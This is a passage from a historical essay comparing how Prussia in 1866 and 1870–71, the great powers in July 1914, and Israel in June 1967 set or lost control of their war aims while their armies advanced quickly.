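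Pfitzner argues that the 1879 alliance between Germany and Austria would almost certainly have been impossible if Prussian soldiers had occupied Vienna. That is probably right, though Austria took longer to forgive than Pfitzner suggests. In July 1870 some of Franz Joseph's advisers wanted to join France against Prussia. Hungarian opposition, fear of Russia and the speed of Prussia's victories that August held them back. Prussia's moderation in 1866 and its quick victories in 1870 both helped keep Austria neutral.

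### Sedan and the missing signature

The war of 1870 grew out of a dispute over whether a relative of King Wilhelm might take the Spanish throne. Bismarck shortened a telegram about the king's talks with the French ambassador so that it read like a rebuff, and sent it to the newspapers, hoping that France would attack first. France declared war on 19 July.

The Prussian infantry no longer had the better weapon. The French rifle, the chassepot, outranged the Prussian needle-gun, as the historian Christopher Clark writes in his LRB review of Rachel Chrastil's *Bismarck's War*. But French mobilisation left 280,000 men scattered along a two-hundred-mile line. Supply trains reached Metz and then could not leave, because troop trains were coming the other way. Railwaymen pushed the supply trains into sidings with no unloading facilities, and when the Germans took the city in October they found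 16,000 freight cars full of supplies.

The battle of Gravelotte on 18 August 1870 shows the difference between tactical speed and operational tempo. French rifle fire stopped the Prussian Guards about six hundred yards from their objective and caused more than 8,000 casualties, mostly within twenty minutes. The Germans lost around 20,000 men that day, and the French officially lost 12,000. Yet the Germans cut off the largest French army, drove it back into Metz and besieged it there.

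Napoleon III was with the other main army, which tried to reach Metz. Moltke's forces trapped it at Sedan on 1 September, and the emperor surrendered the next day with 104,000 men. Bismarck hoped to discuss peace with him, but Napoleon replied that he was a prisoner and that peace was a matter for the government in Paris, where the Empress Eugénie was regent. Two days later, on 4 September, a rising in Paris overthrew the empire, and republican politicians set up a Government of National Defence.

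Pfitzner suggests that the emperor's capture may have left nobody in France with the authority to make peace. Bismarck could still talk to Jules Favre, the new foreign minister, who came to see him on 19 September as the German armies closed in on Paris. But Favre's government was unelected, and he had publicly promised not to give up an inch of French soil. He wanted an armistice so that France could hold elections. Bismarck asked for Strasbourg and other fortresses in return, and Favre refused.

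By then Germany had decided that it wanted territory. On 20 August, twelve days before Sedan, the crown prince noted in his diary, published as the *Diary of the Emperor Frederick*, that Alsace was among "our conditions". He wrote that Moltke was determined to march on Paris, while Bismarck was "moderate and by no means sanguine". It is unclear whether Napoleon could have signed away Alsace and kept his throne. The republicans who replaced him were even less free to cede it. On 31 October, after Parisians learned at about the same time of the surrender of Metz and of new armistice talks, several hundred of them marched on the city hall. National Guards seized members of the government inside, which gave any minister who considered signing reason to fear another revolt.

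Meanwhile France drew on the resources that Clausewitz had said no country can commit to a first battle. The new government raised fresh armies in the provinces and authorised some three hundred irregular units, totalling about 57,600 men. According to the LRB review, these irregulars killed only about a thousand German soldiers, but Moltke had to use 105,000 troops, roughly as many men as the French had lost at Sedan, to guard his supplies and communications.

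### Moltke, Bismarck and the siege of Paris

The siege of Paris began on 19 September and lasted more than four months. Bismarck worried that the neutral powers would intervene if it dragged on. Russia used the war to renounce the limits that Britain and France had placed on its Black Sea fleet in 1856, and the powers arranged a conference in London for January. Bismarck feared that the delegates might discuss the French war as well.

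Bismarck therefore wanted to shell the city into surrender quickly. Moltke preferred to starve it out, and he refused to open fire until he had enough guns and ammunition in place. In December the guns had still not fired on the city, and Bismarck had been pressing for them to start, although the editors' introduction to one of his letters from that month describes him as less interested than Moltke in continuing the bombardment. The shelling of Paris began in January, but most historians think the food shortage did far more to bring about the surrender.

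The generals also shut Bismarck out of their meetings, saying he was a civilian, and he had to follow the campaign in the press. The Versailles chapter of Bismarck's *Gedanken und Erinnerungen* (1905), the German edition of his memoirs, calls this a "military boycott". He says he learned of it when he overheard two generals discussing the arrangements for keeping him away.

Bismarck's December letter to the king, published as *The Struggle for Civilian or Military Control of the War against France*, describes a small incident that shows how the army could act before he could intervene. Moltke had prepared a letter to General Trochu, the governor of Paris, to be sent when news arrived that the Germans had taken Orléans. Bismarck heard about it from a staff officer in the morning and assumed he had time to raise it with Wilhelm. The king agreed to stop the letter, but it had already gone to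 the outposts.

Bismarck feared that Paris would take any German overture as a sign that Germany needed peace soon. The same worry about signals appears in Slantchev's model of wartime bargaining. Bismarck asked the king to have the generals consult him whenever their discussions touched on politics, and to let him question the general staff.

In his 1871 essay "On Strategy", which Pfitzner quotes, Moltke argued that policy has its decisive effect at the beginning and end of a war. Since a government may raise its demands or settle for less during the war, the army can't know in advance how much success it will need. It should therefore aim for the most it can achieve with the means it has. Strategy serves policy best this way, he wrote, "but in its actions is fully independent of policy".

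Moltke had a point, since a general who holds back because the cabinet may want only a small success could leave it with none. But he assumed that a bigger victory always gives the government more choices. Sedan was about as complete as a victory can be, and afterwards Bismarck had fewer people to negotiate with. According to the crown prince, Moltke said in January 1871 that once Paris fell he meant to push into the south of France until he could dictate terms. When asked about the politics, he said he concerned himself only with military matters.

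Bismarck replied in his memoirs that an army's task is to destroy the enemy's forces, but a war's purpose is a peace that suits the state's policy. Political leaders must therefore still decide what the war should achieve and where it should stop while the fighting lasts. On this point he was closer to Clausewitz. Pfitzner notes that Clausewitz's passage about seating the commander in the cabinet originally had the ministers share in the commander's decisions, but the second edition of *On War*, published in 1853, changed it so that the commander would share in theirs. German officers could therefore cite the book to support their independence.

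Historians disagree about how far this was a quarrel between a civilian and soldiers. Pfitzner treats it as one, and as the start of a tradition that ran through German planning before 1914. In *Bismarck* (2025), a reassessment of the dispute, Nübel points out that Bismarck held the rank of major general and used it to press his views on military questions. Nübel describes the king, Bismarck and Moltke as having overlapping powers that they kept renegotiating. In *Diplomacy and the Military in France and Prussia, 1870* (2008), Showalter thinks soldiers on both sides consistently played a minor part in that year's diplomacy.

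Nübel's version fits the evidence better. Bismarck interfered with the route to Vienna in 1866 and with the siege guns in 1870, so he was hardly defending a clear boundary between politics and operations. Because political and military powers overlapped, the outcome depended heavily on Wilhelm. He had ruled on peace with Austria within days, but in France he let the quarrel run until January, when he forbade Moltke to correspond with the French about surrender and ordered him to keep Bismarck informed.

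### An armistice to produce a government

Paris was almost out of food when Favre returned to German headquarters in late January. The guns stopped on the night of the 26th, and he and Bismarck signed an armistice on the 28th. It ran at first for three weeks, during which France elected a National Assembly. In September, Germany had refused Favre a truce for elections unless France surrendered fortresses. Now Germany needed the elections too, because only an elected government could give up territory with much hope that the decision would last.

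The assembly chose Adolphe Thiers, a veteran politician who had opposed the war, to lead the government. He signed preliminary terms on 26 February. France lost Alsace and part of Lorraine, including Metz, and had to pay five billion francs. It kept Belfort, a fortress that had held out for 103 days, in exchange for letting German troops parade through Paris.

Even then the new government nearly collapsed. The Commune, a revolutionary rising fed by anger at how the government had conducted the war, took control of Paris on 18 March. By May, Germany was helping to rebuild the army it had destroyed eight months earlier, releasing French prisoners so that Thiers had enough soldiers to suppress the Commune and France had a government that could carry out the peace. The two governments signed the final treaty at Frankfurt on 10 May, while the Commune still held the city.

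### What Alsace-Lorraine cost

In 1866 Bismarck warned against cutting pieces off a state and leaving its people to seek foreign help to recover them. In 1871 he did this to France. He strongly supported the annexation, so it can't be blamed on the generals, though they also wanted Metz and the Vosges mountains as a defensive barrier. Public opinion in Germany also favored taking Alsace.

The annexation gave French nationalists a cause for the next forty years. It also limited Germany's diplomatic options, because any country that fell out with Germany could count on French interest in an alliance. France and Russia formed one in the early 1890s. Pfitzner adds that the new provinces gave Germany little protection because they were only a short buffer in front of the industrial Rhineland.

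Clark doubts that a gentler treaty would have avoided this. He thinks France would have sought a Russian alliance even if it had kept Alsace-Lorraine, because a strong, united Germany had replaced a divided one. He seems right about the alliance, but losing the provinces seems to have made German power harder for France to accept. France and Germany tried several times to improve relations after 1871, and the lost provinces were an obstacle each time. If France had only feared German power, it could have adjusted to it, as Austria did after 1866.

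*Bismarck after 50 Years*, by Eyck, describes a generation of German historians who passed lightly over Bismarck's mistakes because his achievements seemed so glorious. By 1923 Germany had lost a world war and Alsace-Lorraine, and the mistakes were harder to ignore. But later events also give reasons to judge the 1871 settlement less harshly, since the peace lasted 43 years and the crisis that ended it began in the Balkans.

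### Why the endings differed

Prussia's speed in 1866 gave Austria an early reason to settle and left France little time to turn an offer of mediation into a threat. The peace still depended on Bismarck getting the king to stop asking for more, and on Austria having an emperor who could accept the result.

Limiting the war aims while the enemy still had a government able to meet them mattered more than fixing them early. In 1866 Wilhelm was still adding to his demands three weeks after Königgrätz, whereas in 1870 Germany had settled on Alsace before Sedan. That demand stayed the same as the French government changed, and the new government was too weak politically to accept it. Germany might have reached a settlement if it had demanded less, or if it had faced an emperor secure enough to survive accepting the larger demand.

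Speed was only part of the reason France lost its government. Napoleon III had chosen to travel with his army, and a slower defeat might have brought down his regime anyway. But the first serious French defeats came on 4–6 August, which left the empire barely four weeks to ask for terms before Sedan. The fall of the empire raised the question of who could speak for the losing side, as did the killing of Iran's leader in 2026. Moltke was more pessimistic about fast victories than his admirers were, and after 1871 he no longer expected even the greatest successes to end a war with France quickly.

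| War | Battlefield decision | War aims settled | Settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria, 1866 | 3 July (Königgrätz) | About 25 July, when Wilhelm gave way to Bismarck | Preliminary peace 26 July; Peace of Prague 23 August |
| France, 1870–71 | 1–2 September 1870 (Sedan) | Alsace by 20 August 1870; final borders and indemnity in February 1871 | Preliminary peace 26 February 1871, after an armistice on 28 January; Treaty of Frankfurt 10 May |

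## July 1914: mobilisation timetables and the diplomacy that ran out of time

The elder Moltke's successors built Germany's war plan on a quick victory over France, despite his doubts. By 1914 the other continental powers had copied the Prussian system of general staffs, reservists and railway timetables. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and France with Russia. Britain had understandings with France and Russia but had not promised to fight. From 28 July to 4 August, a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew all five powers into war. Historians still argue about how far the timetables were to blame.

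### How mobilisation worked

Most soldiers in a conscript army were reservists who lived at home in peacetime. Mobilisation called them to depots, where they collected uniforms and rifles while officials requisitioned horses. Trains then took the completed units to the frontier, where they formed armies. In August 1914 Germany used about 11,000 trains for this in roughly two weeks, and one crossed the main Rhine bridge at Cologne about every ten minutes. Such a schedule had very little slack. A train that stopped at a junction blocked the ones behind it, and artillerymen who arrived before their horses could not move their guns.

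Historians disagree about how rigid Germany's plans were after the troops left their trains. Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, describes a plan that fixed each day's destination in advance. Bechet, a historian at the University of Liège, finds that German planners were strict about mobilisation, rail transport and unloading, but considered detailed plans for the subsequent fighting an armchair fantasy. Both agree that the rail movements were rigidly planned, and these mattered most in July.

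Days counted most for Germany because it expected to fight France and Russia together. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the general staff until 1906, proposed to destroy the French army about forty days after mobilising and then move his troops east, before Russia was ready. The plan could work only if

*f* + *t* < *r* − *h*,

where *f* is the number of days Germany needed to beat France, *t* the time it took to move the army east, *r* the time Russia needed from the start of its preparations to attack in strength, and *h* the head start Russia already had when Germany began. From about 1910, as Stein notes, German intelligence could see that Russia was mobilising faster, so *r* was falling. Once Russia began preparing in late July 1914, *h* rose by one with every day that Germany waited.

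The younger Helmuth von Moltke succeeded Schlieffen and made the timing even tighter. Schlieffen had meant to go around the French fortresses through both Belgium and the Netherlands. Moltke left the Netherlands alone so that Germany could trade through it if it was blockaded. His armies then had to pass through a narrow part of Belgium, past the fortress city of Liège, which he planned to seize in the first days of the war, before the Belgians could prepare its defences. In 1913 he also stopped updating the alternative plan, which sent most of the army east.

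The French and Russian armies could mobilise and then wait behind their own frontiers while diplomats talked. Germany's mobilisation order set off an invasion of Luxembourg within a day and of Belgium within three. Germany's civilian leaders had accepted the march through Belgium, but most accounts say the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned about the planned early attack on Liège only on 31 July.

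### Four quiet weeks and a 48-hour deadline

On 28 June a young Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Leaders in Vienna blamed Serbia, and most wanted a war. On 5 July the German emperor, Wilhelm II, promised to support them even if Russia intervened.

Little happened in public for the next two and a half weeks. Annika Mombauer, in 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, explains that Vienna was waiting partly because many soldiers were on leave for the harvest. It also wanted the French president, Raymond Poincaré, to finish a state visit to Russia, so that he and the tsar couldn't agree on a response in person. Austria delivered its ultimatum at 6 p.m. on 23 July, just as Poincaré was leaving for home by sea. Serbia had 48 hours to accept demands that the Austrian ministers had written expecting it to refuse. Austria's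 envoy in Belgrade had orders to break off relations whatever the answer.

The powers had almost four weeks between the assassination of Franz Ferdinand and Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, but Vienna and Berlin deliberately kept the other capitals from using that time. This weakens any account in which diplomacy simply ran out of time.

Serbia accepted nearly all of Austria-Hungary's demands, but the Austrian envoy left anyway. The Austrian chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, would have preferred to wait until about 12 August to declare war, because his army could not attack before then. The foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, pushed him to move sooner and declared war on 28 July, largely to head off mediation.

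### A halt in Belgrade

Wilhelm read the Serbian reply on the morning of 28 July and decided there was no longer any reason for war. He suggested that Austria occupy Belgrade, which lay on the border, and hold it until Serbia kept its promises. Bethmann sent the idea to Vienna that evening, after Austria had declared war. He left out Wilhelm's conclusion that there was no reason for war and told his ambassador not to give the impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria back.

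The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, took up a similar plan the next day. Austria would hold Belgrade to bargain with, and Russia could tell its public that Serbia had survived. But Rauchensteiner, in *The First World War*, notes that the Austrian army had no plan for stopping there. It meant to take the city only after conquering large parts of Serbia. Vienna would probably have refused a halt even with a suitable military plan, since its ministers had already decided that a purely diplomatic success was worthless. Still, a government that wanted to accept would have had to ask its generals for an operation they had never prepared.

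### Russia mobilises twice

Russian ministers decided on 24 and 25 July to support Serbia, and on the 26th they began a "period preparatory to war", measures that would let the army mobilise faster later. In the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the ministers' attempt to keep these measures secret shows they knew the measures could provoke Germany. German intelligence noticed them anyway, and in a memorandum that reached Bethmann on 29 July, Moltke warned that Germany's military situation was "becoming from day to day more unfavorable".

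Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted to mobilise only the four military districts that faced Austria, to put pressure on Vienna without threatening Berlin. The generals had no workable plan for this. They said that a partial mobilisation would disrupt the general one if Germany then joined the war, because both relied on the same railways and reservists. On the evening of 29 July Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation. The telegraph office was about to send out the order when a conciliatory telegram arrived from Kaiser Wilhelm, and Nicholas cancelled general mobilisation and allowed the partial one instead.

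The next afternoon, Sazonov again persuaded the Tsar to order general mobilisation. The chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, had promised to smash his telephone once he had the order, so that nobody could reach him to withdraw it. The order went out early that evening.

Meanwhile Bethmann had started to back away. Until then he had thought Russia was bluffing. On the 29th he heard about the partial mobilisation and that Britain would probably fight. At 3 a.m. on the 30th he cabled Vienna, telling it to accept negotiations and saying Germany would not let Austria drag it into a world war "wantonly and without regard to our advice". Later that day Moltke urged Conrad to mobilise against Russia at once. Berchtold, who had both messages, asked who was in charge in Berlin.

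### 31 July and 1 August, by the hour

News of the Russian mobilisation reached Berlin around noon on 31 July. Within about an hour, Wilhelm proclaimed a state of "imminent danger of war", the last step before mobilisation. Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop its preparations and France eighteen hours to say whether it would stay neutral. The German ambassador delivered the ultimatum to Russia at about midnight. That day Grey also offered to leave France and Russia to face the consequences if they rejected a reasonable German proposal, but Berlin had already heard about the Russian mobilisation.

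The ultimatum to Russia expired at noon on 1 August without a reply. According to *On This Day*, a chronology of the war, France ordered mobilisation at 3.40 p.m. and Germany at 5 p.m. Paris clocks ran an hour behind Berlin's, so the French order came twenty minutes before the German one, and neither government was responding to the other's order.

At 11.14 that morning, Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, had sent a telegram reporting that Britain would stay neutral if Germany did not attack France, as The Gazette's *World War 1* recounts from research by the historian Harry Young. The telegram might have changed the German mobilisation order, but by the time officials in Berlin had decoded it and brought it to the palace, Wilhelm had signed the order and Moltke had driven off with it.

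Wilhelm called Moltke back and said they could now fight Russia alone and "simply march the whole of our army to the east", as HistoryNet quotes him. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. It had taken a year of work, and if the Kaiser insisted, he would arrive in the east with a disorganised crowd of armed men who had no supplies. Wilhelm answered that Moltke's uncle would have given a different answer. Moltke also raised a strategic objection, that France was mobilising too and would be free to attack Germany from behind.

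They compromised by agreeing that the army would deploy in the west as planned and that large forces could move east afterwards. Wilhelm cabled King George V that for technical reasons his mobilisation had to go ahead on both fronts, but that he would not attack France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality. He also stopped, over Moltke's protests, the division that was about to enter Luxembourg. A small party had already occupied a railway station just across the border, and a second party drove up to call it back. At about the time of this argument, the German ambassador in St Petersburg handed over the declaration of war on Russia.

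George V replied late that night that there must have been a misunderstanding. Wilhelm told Moltke that he could do as he liked, and the march into Luxembourg went ahead. Historians still disagree about what Grey had said to Lichnowsky, but there was no British offer for Germany to accept. Moltke's refusal therefore didn't prevent peace in Europe, and the Kaiser's plan would still have left Germany at war with Russia.

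### Could the army have turned east?

Hermann von Staab, a senior officer in the railway section of the general staff, took Moltke's answer as an insult to his department. In the 1920s he published a book arguing that the trains could have gone east. Barbara Tuchman, who made the story famous in *The Guns of August* (1962), says that in his charts four of the seven German armies reached the Russian front by 15 August and the other three stayed to defend the west.

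Staab may well have been right about the railways, but his scheme moved four armies, while Wilhelm had asked for all of them. He also worked it out years later, without the pressure of having to give the emperor an immediate answer. No current eastern timetable existed in August 1914, because Moltke had cancelled the annual work on it the year before.

Austria-Hungary attempted something similar that same week. It had one deployment plan for a war with Serbia and another for a war with Russia, and Rauchensteiner writes that Conrad repeatedly said he could switch between them until the fifth day of mobilisation. On 31 July, the fourth day, his railway staff told him it was too late to turn the trains carrying the Second Army. The army travelled to the Serbian frontier, got off, and later took other trains to the Russian front, where much of it arrived too late for the opening battles. This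 makes Moltke's caution easier to understand, although better planning might have kept the switch possible.

### Did the timetables cause the war?

In *War by Timetable* (1969), A. J. P. Taylor argued that no statesman in 1914 had wanted a general war. In his account, they used mobilisation as a threat, as governments had done before, but their staffs' plans for rapid mobilisation meant they could not make the threat without starting the war. Tuchman similarly wrote that "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

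Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, traces the tight mobilisation schedules to a mistaken belief, common across Europe, that attackers would win quickly. Machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defence, as did railways, which could bring up a defender's reserves faster than an attacker could advance on foot. But governments that believe in the attack will think that mobilising a few days early brings a large advantage. In terms of Fearon's bargaining model, this belief increased the apparent advantage of striking first and so narrowed the range of deals that looked safer than war. Van Evera adds that the belief makes governments more secretive and the consequences of a fait accompli harder to control. Austria's ultimatum and Russia's hidden preparations both fit this pattern.

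In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, also published in 1984, the political scientist Jack Snyder argued that the generals were so attached to attacking because it served their armies' interests as organisations. An army that attacks can fight the battle it has rehearsed, and it has a stronger claim to money and to freedom from civilian interference. Moltke's own views give this argument some support. Stein shows that Moltke expected a long war, as did several leading German military writers, but he kept a plan that made sense only for a short one. The faith in attack evidently didn't depend on confidence in a quick victory.

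In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (winter 1990–91), Trachtenberg challenged the idea that statesmen lost control, arguing that they generally understood that a Russian general mobilisation would lead to war and ordered it knowing this. When France and Russia negotiated their alliance in 1892, a French general told the tsar at the time that mobilisation meant a declaration of war, and the tsar agreed. The Russian general in charge of mobilisation in 1914 later called the exchange of telegrams after 24 July mere staging. Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia* questions how much Nicholas understood, and suggests that he thought Germany, like Russia, could mobilise and then wait. He did not know about the plan for Liège. A ruler could understand that mobilising would probably bring war and still misjudge how many days were left.

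Governments also gave up military advantages for political reasons. According to an article on 1914-1918-online, Poincaré kept French troops ten kilometres behind the frontier so that no accident could make France look like the aggressor. Bethmann held back German mobilisation until Russia had mobilised, for much the same reason. Both decisions lost time that the generals thought precious, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that mobilisation schedules determined policy.

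Trachtenberg's 2017 essay concedes more to the other side, largely accepting the argument that Russia's general mobilisation cut short negotiations that might otherwise have succeeded. But he adds that those negotiations had begun only because the military measures frightened people into them. Bethmann sent his 3 a.m. telegram seeking a settlement because Russia had started to mobilise, but the same steps persuaded Moltke that Germany couldn't wait for one. Trachtenberg is struck by how little thought any capital gave to what the settlement might contain. He thinks Russia took military action too quickly and Britain was too slow to act politically.

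Dale Copeland, who responds to him in the same forum, thinks the order of the mobilisations hardly matters, because Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, finds in the German archives that decision-makers knowingly risked war because they expected their position to get worse. Her finding supports part of Copeland's case, though accepting a risk isn't the same as preferring the outcome. Bethmann's wavering on the night of 29–30 July suggests that he, at least, would have accepted a diplomatic success.

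The timetables therefore don't explain why there was a war. Austria had decided to fight Serbia long before any army needed to hurry, and Germany had accepted the risk. The timetables did shorten the last stage of the crisis from weeks to days, but their clearest effect was on how far the war spread. Because of Moltke's plan, a war over Serbia began in the west with an attack on Belgium, which had no part in the dispute. The British cabinet was divided about going to war for France, and the invasion gave Grey the reason he needed to intervene.

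### How fast plans take away choices

In all three eastern empires, leaders sought a limited measure and found that their staffs had not prepared it. Sazonov wanted to mobilise against Austria alone, the advocates of a halt in Belgrade needed an Austrian army that could stop there, and Wilhelm wanted to fight only Russia. A fast deployment needs an exact schedule, which takes months to prepare, so a staff perfects the version it thinks most likely and neglects or drops the rest. It does this in peacetime and in secret, and politicians rarely ask which options have been dropped. They find out in a crisis, when only the officers who wrote the plan can tell them whether it can be changed. Wilhelm therefore had no way of checking Moltke's answer on the evening of 1 August.

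Speed did not make this inevitable. The elder Moltke had prepared for a two-front war with a large deployment in the east, and his nephew could have kept that timetable up to date with some staff work. Clausewitz compared an unstoppable war to a mine that can explode only in the direction its makers have set, and by 1914 the German government had let its general staff set that direction.

A pre-programmed military response has the same weakness as the mobilisation plans of 1914, since specialists write its options before anyone knows what the crisis will be about. But people had to carry out the 1914 plans over hours and days, which left time to intervene. Nicholas took back a mobilisation order just before the telegrams went out, and Wilhelm stopped a division at the border. An automated force, of the kind researchers now test in simulated crises, could remove that time unless its designers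 build in a pause. It could also be more flexible than a railway timetable, because software can recalculate in seconds a schedule that took Moltke's staff a year. The benefit to leaders depends on whether anyone has programmed the limited options they might want.

### The dates

The fast plan failed within six weeks. French and British forces stopped the German advance on the Marne, east of Paris, and on 9 September 1914 the Germans began to retreat. That day Bethmann approved a provisional list of war aims, which included taking French territory and controlling Belgium. The German historian Fritz Fischer later published the list from the archives and, as Time notes, used it to explain why a compromise peace remained unattainable.

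| War | Battlefield decision | War aims settled | Settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First World War, 1914–18 | 5–12 September 1914 (the Marne) ended hopes of a quick German victory; Germany's defeat came in autumn 1918 | Germany drew up a first list on 9 September 1914 and argued over it for the rest of the war | Armistice 11 November 1918; Treaty of Versailles 28 June 1919 |

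## Israel in June 1967: war aims set while the army was moving

Israel's ministers approved a limited war in June 1967, and within days their army had taken far more land than they had asked for. Israel attacked Egypt on the morning of 5 June. By the evening of 10 June it had beaten Egypt, Jordan and Syria and captured territory about three times its own size. Four days after the fighting stopped, the ministers began to discuss what to do with most of this land.

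### What the cabinet wanted on 5 June

On 14 May Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, started moving troops into Sinai, the desert peninsula on Israel's southern border. He had the UN withdraw its peacekeepers from Sinai and then closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's sea route to Asia. Israel called up its reservists, whom the economy could not spare for long. For two weeks the ministers argued over whether to attack. The United States urged them to wait, while their generals told them that more people would die with every day of delay.

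On 4 June, Israel's cabinet voted for a strike aimed at "liberating Israel from encirclement and preventing the impending assault", according to the text in Oren's *Levi Eshkol, Forgotten Hero* (2003). The decision named no territory. Levi Eshkol, the prime minister, had just given up the defence ministry to a political rival, Moshe Dayan, and made him promise not to go beyond the war plan the cabinet approved. Hadassah Magazine reports that the chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, had at first planned only to seize the Gaza Strip and trade it for the reopening of the Straits of Tiran.

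The army had plans for an occupation when the cabinet had no policy on whether to have one. The Forward's *Israel says 1967 land conquests weren't planned* describes a 1963 staff order for setting up military governments in the West Bank, Sinai, the Syrian heights and southern Lebanon. The staff expected foreign pressure to force an early withdrawal, but added that Israel might get a chance to keep the land "indefinitely". Such papers are weaker evidence of a deliberate strategy than the article suggests, because armies plan for many things their governments never choose.

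### The race against a ceasefire

Israel had conquered Sinai in 1956, but American pressure had forced it to withdraw. The ministers expected the UN to stop this war quickly too. New Politics quotes Rabin's memoirs, in which Dayan argues on 1 June that Israel would probably have only three or four days before outsiders halted the fighting. The army therefore had to move fast enough to break the Egyptians before diplomats in New York agreed on a ceasefire.

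Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's airfields at 7.30 on 5 June and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground that morning. By evening they had also crippled the Jordanian and Syrian air forces. The next day the Egyptian army in Sinai was collapsing.

Eshkol spent the first hours writing to Western leaders and directing efforts to delay a ceasefire. Oren says the United States quietly helped with the delay while Israel was fighting Egypt. The State Department's Office of the Historian says American diplomacy aimed at ending the fighting. Both may be right, since a government can support a ceasefire without hurrying it.

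The expected ceasefire also made seizing more land seem like a way to keep Israel's options open. Israel could later trade or return any land it had taken, but it would lose the chance to take more once the ceasefire began.

### Sinai, Jerusalem and the West Bank

The security cabinet, the committee of ministers that supervises the army, held its first meeting of the war on the evening of 6 June, more than 30 hours after the fighting began. Yaacov Lozowick, a former Israeli state archivist, describes the released minutes in Tablet. The same ministers who in February had debated what calibre of weapon to use in answering Syrian fire spent an hour and a half hearing what the army had already captured.

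The government had wanted to defeat the Egyptian army in Sinai and end the blockade. On 6 June the ministers approved the capture of Sharm el-Sheikh, which overlooks the straits. According to the London Review of Books' review of *1967*, Tom Segev's history of the war, Dayan had for political reasons ruled out approaching the Suez Canal. The army reached it within four days anyway. Lozowick thinks Dayan himself decided to go to the canal, after telling his colleagues for several days that it was a poor idea.

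The government had not wanted a war with Jordan. Eshkol warned King Hussein to stay out, but Jordanian guns shelled west Jerusalem on the first day. That night two ministers, Menachem Begin and Yigal Allon, proposed taking the eastern half of the city, including the Old City, which contains Judaism's holiest site. Eshkol thought Israel would eventually have to give it back. According to the Israel State Archives' *Security Cabinet meetings between June 5th and July 19th*, the ministers decided on 6 June to take the West Bank's hills but to leave the Old City alone unless Dayan judged otherwise.

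At dawn on 7 June Eshkol offered Hussein a ceasefire if Hussein agreed to peace talks and took back command of his army from the Egyptian general he had put in charge. Hussein didn't reply. At 9.30 a.m., 50 hours after the first air strike, the cabinet approved the capture of the Old City. Oren, whose essay sets out to restore Eshkol's reputation, credits him with the decision. Lozowick thinks Dayan had probably decided already, which the previous evening's resolution allowed him to do.

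The ministers discussed the West Bank even less. Troops were already deep inside the territory on 7 June when the security cabinet authorised them to advance to the River Jordan. Lozowick writes that Israel made this choice "almost in a fit of absent-mindedness". Capturing the West Bank, Gaza and east Jerusalem put about 1.4 million Arabs under Israeli rule.

### The order to take the Golan

The Golan Heights are a plateau from which Syrian artillery had been shelling Israeli farms. On 6 June the security cabinet decided that the army would not cross the Syrian border. The next day a majority let the army occupy the demilitarised strips on Israel's side and asked to see plans for the heights. David Elazar, the general commanding in the north, had been developing such plans for years (Tovy, 2025, *From Planning to Execution at the Operational Level of War*).

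Farmers from the border pleaded with the ministers on 8 June, but the ministers again put off a decision. Dayan was the strongest opponent of attacking Syria. He feared that the Soviet Union would intervene to protect it, and said he would rather move the Israeli villages ten or twenty miles back.

Overnight Dayan learned that Egypt had accepted a ceasefire, and he read an intercepted cable in which Nasser urged the Syrians to do the same. At 3.30 a.m. on 9 June Syria announced that it would. Dayan then telephoned Elazar and ordered him to attack. The Center for Israel Education's *June 9, 1967* says he told neither Eshkol nor Rabin. He gave the order more than 90 hours after the first air strike and less than half a day after arguing against such an attack in front of his colleagues.

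Eshkol was furious but let the order stand. Oren puts the ministers' confrontation with Dayan at 8 p.m., though the Israel State Archives list a tense session that morning. Haim Moshe Shapira, the interior minister, protested that they had agreed to nothing of the kind. Near the end of the morning meeting, the ministers learned that the ground troops had not yet entered Syria, and according to Lozowick, nobody commented. The ministers still had time to stop the ground attack, so Dayan's speed only partly explains why they lost control of it.

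That evening five ministers said the army should not open a second attack from the southern Golan. By the following night it had done so. Dayan explained that the Syrian army had collapsed and Israel had to take advantage.

On the last and most dangerous day, Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, warned President Lyndon Johnson that Moscow might take military action if Israel did not stop, and Johnson sent the US Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Eshkol told his commanders to finish quickly, and the fighting ended at about 6 p.m. Speed had let Israel take the heights before a ceasefire took hold and before the Soviet Union acted. Dayan later regretted taking them, saying that by the fourth day the Syrians "were not a threat to us".

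### How success enlarged the aims

Each quick victory made the next objective easier to take, and the approaching ceasefire made it urgent. It was also much easier to start an advance than to stop one. Dayan could start one with a telephone call, but stopping it required a divided cabinet to agree to let Syria go unpunished. Oren recounts that on 9 June Eshkol asked his colleagues whether they could really halt the attack when it was half finished.

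A government that has already decided how much it wants is better able to stop when taking more becomes easy. King Wilhelm's demands also grew after Königgrätz in 1866, but Bismarck knew what he wanted from Austria and argued the king down. In 1967 Israel's ministers had no agreed set of borders to cite when good news from the front encouraged them to go further. Dayan had opposed advancing to the canal, into the Old City and onto the Golan, mostly because of what other countries might do. Once those risks looked smaller, he had little reason left to refuse.

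### The offer of 19 June

After the war, the ministers feared that Washington would again force Israel to withdraw, so they hurried to agree on terms. On 14 June they decided to reunite Jerusalem under Israeli rule. On 19 June the full cabinet considered two proposals for Egypt and Syria. Both offered peace treaties with security arrangements, but only one would base the treaties on the international borders. That version won 10 to 9, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Israeli Government-Designed Peace Plan After June 1967 War*. Eshkol wanted a broader majority, and by the end of the day the ministers had unanimously approved a text that mentioned both the borders and Israel's "security requirements".

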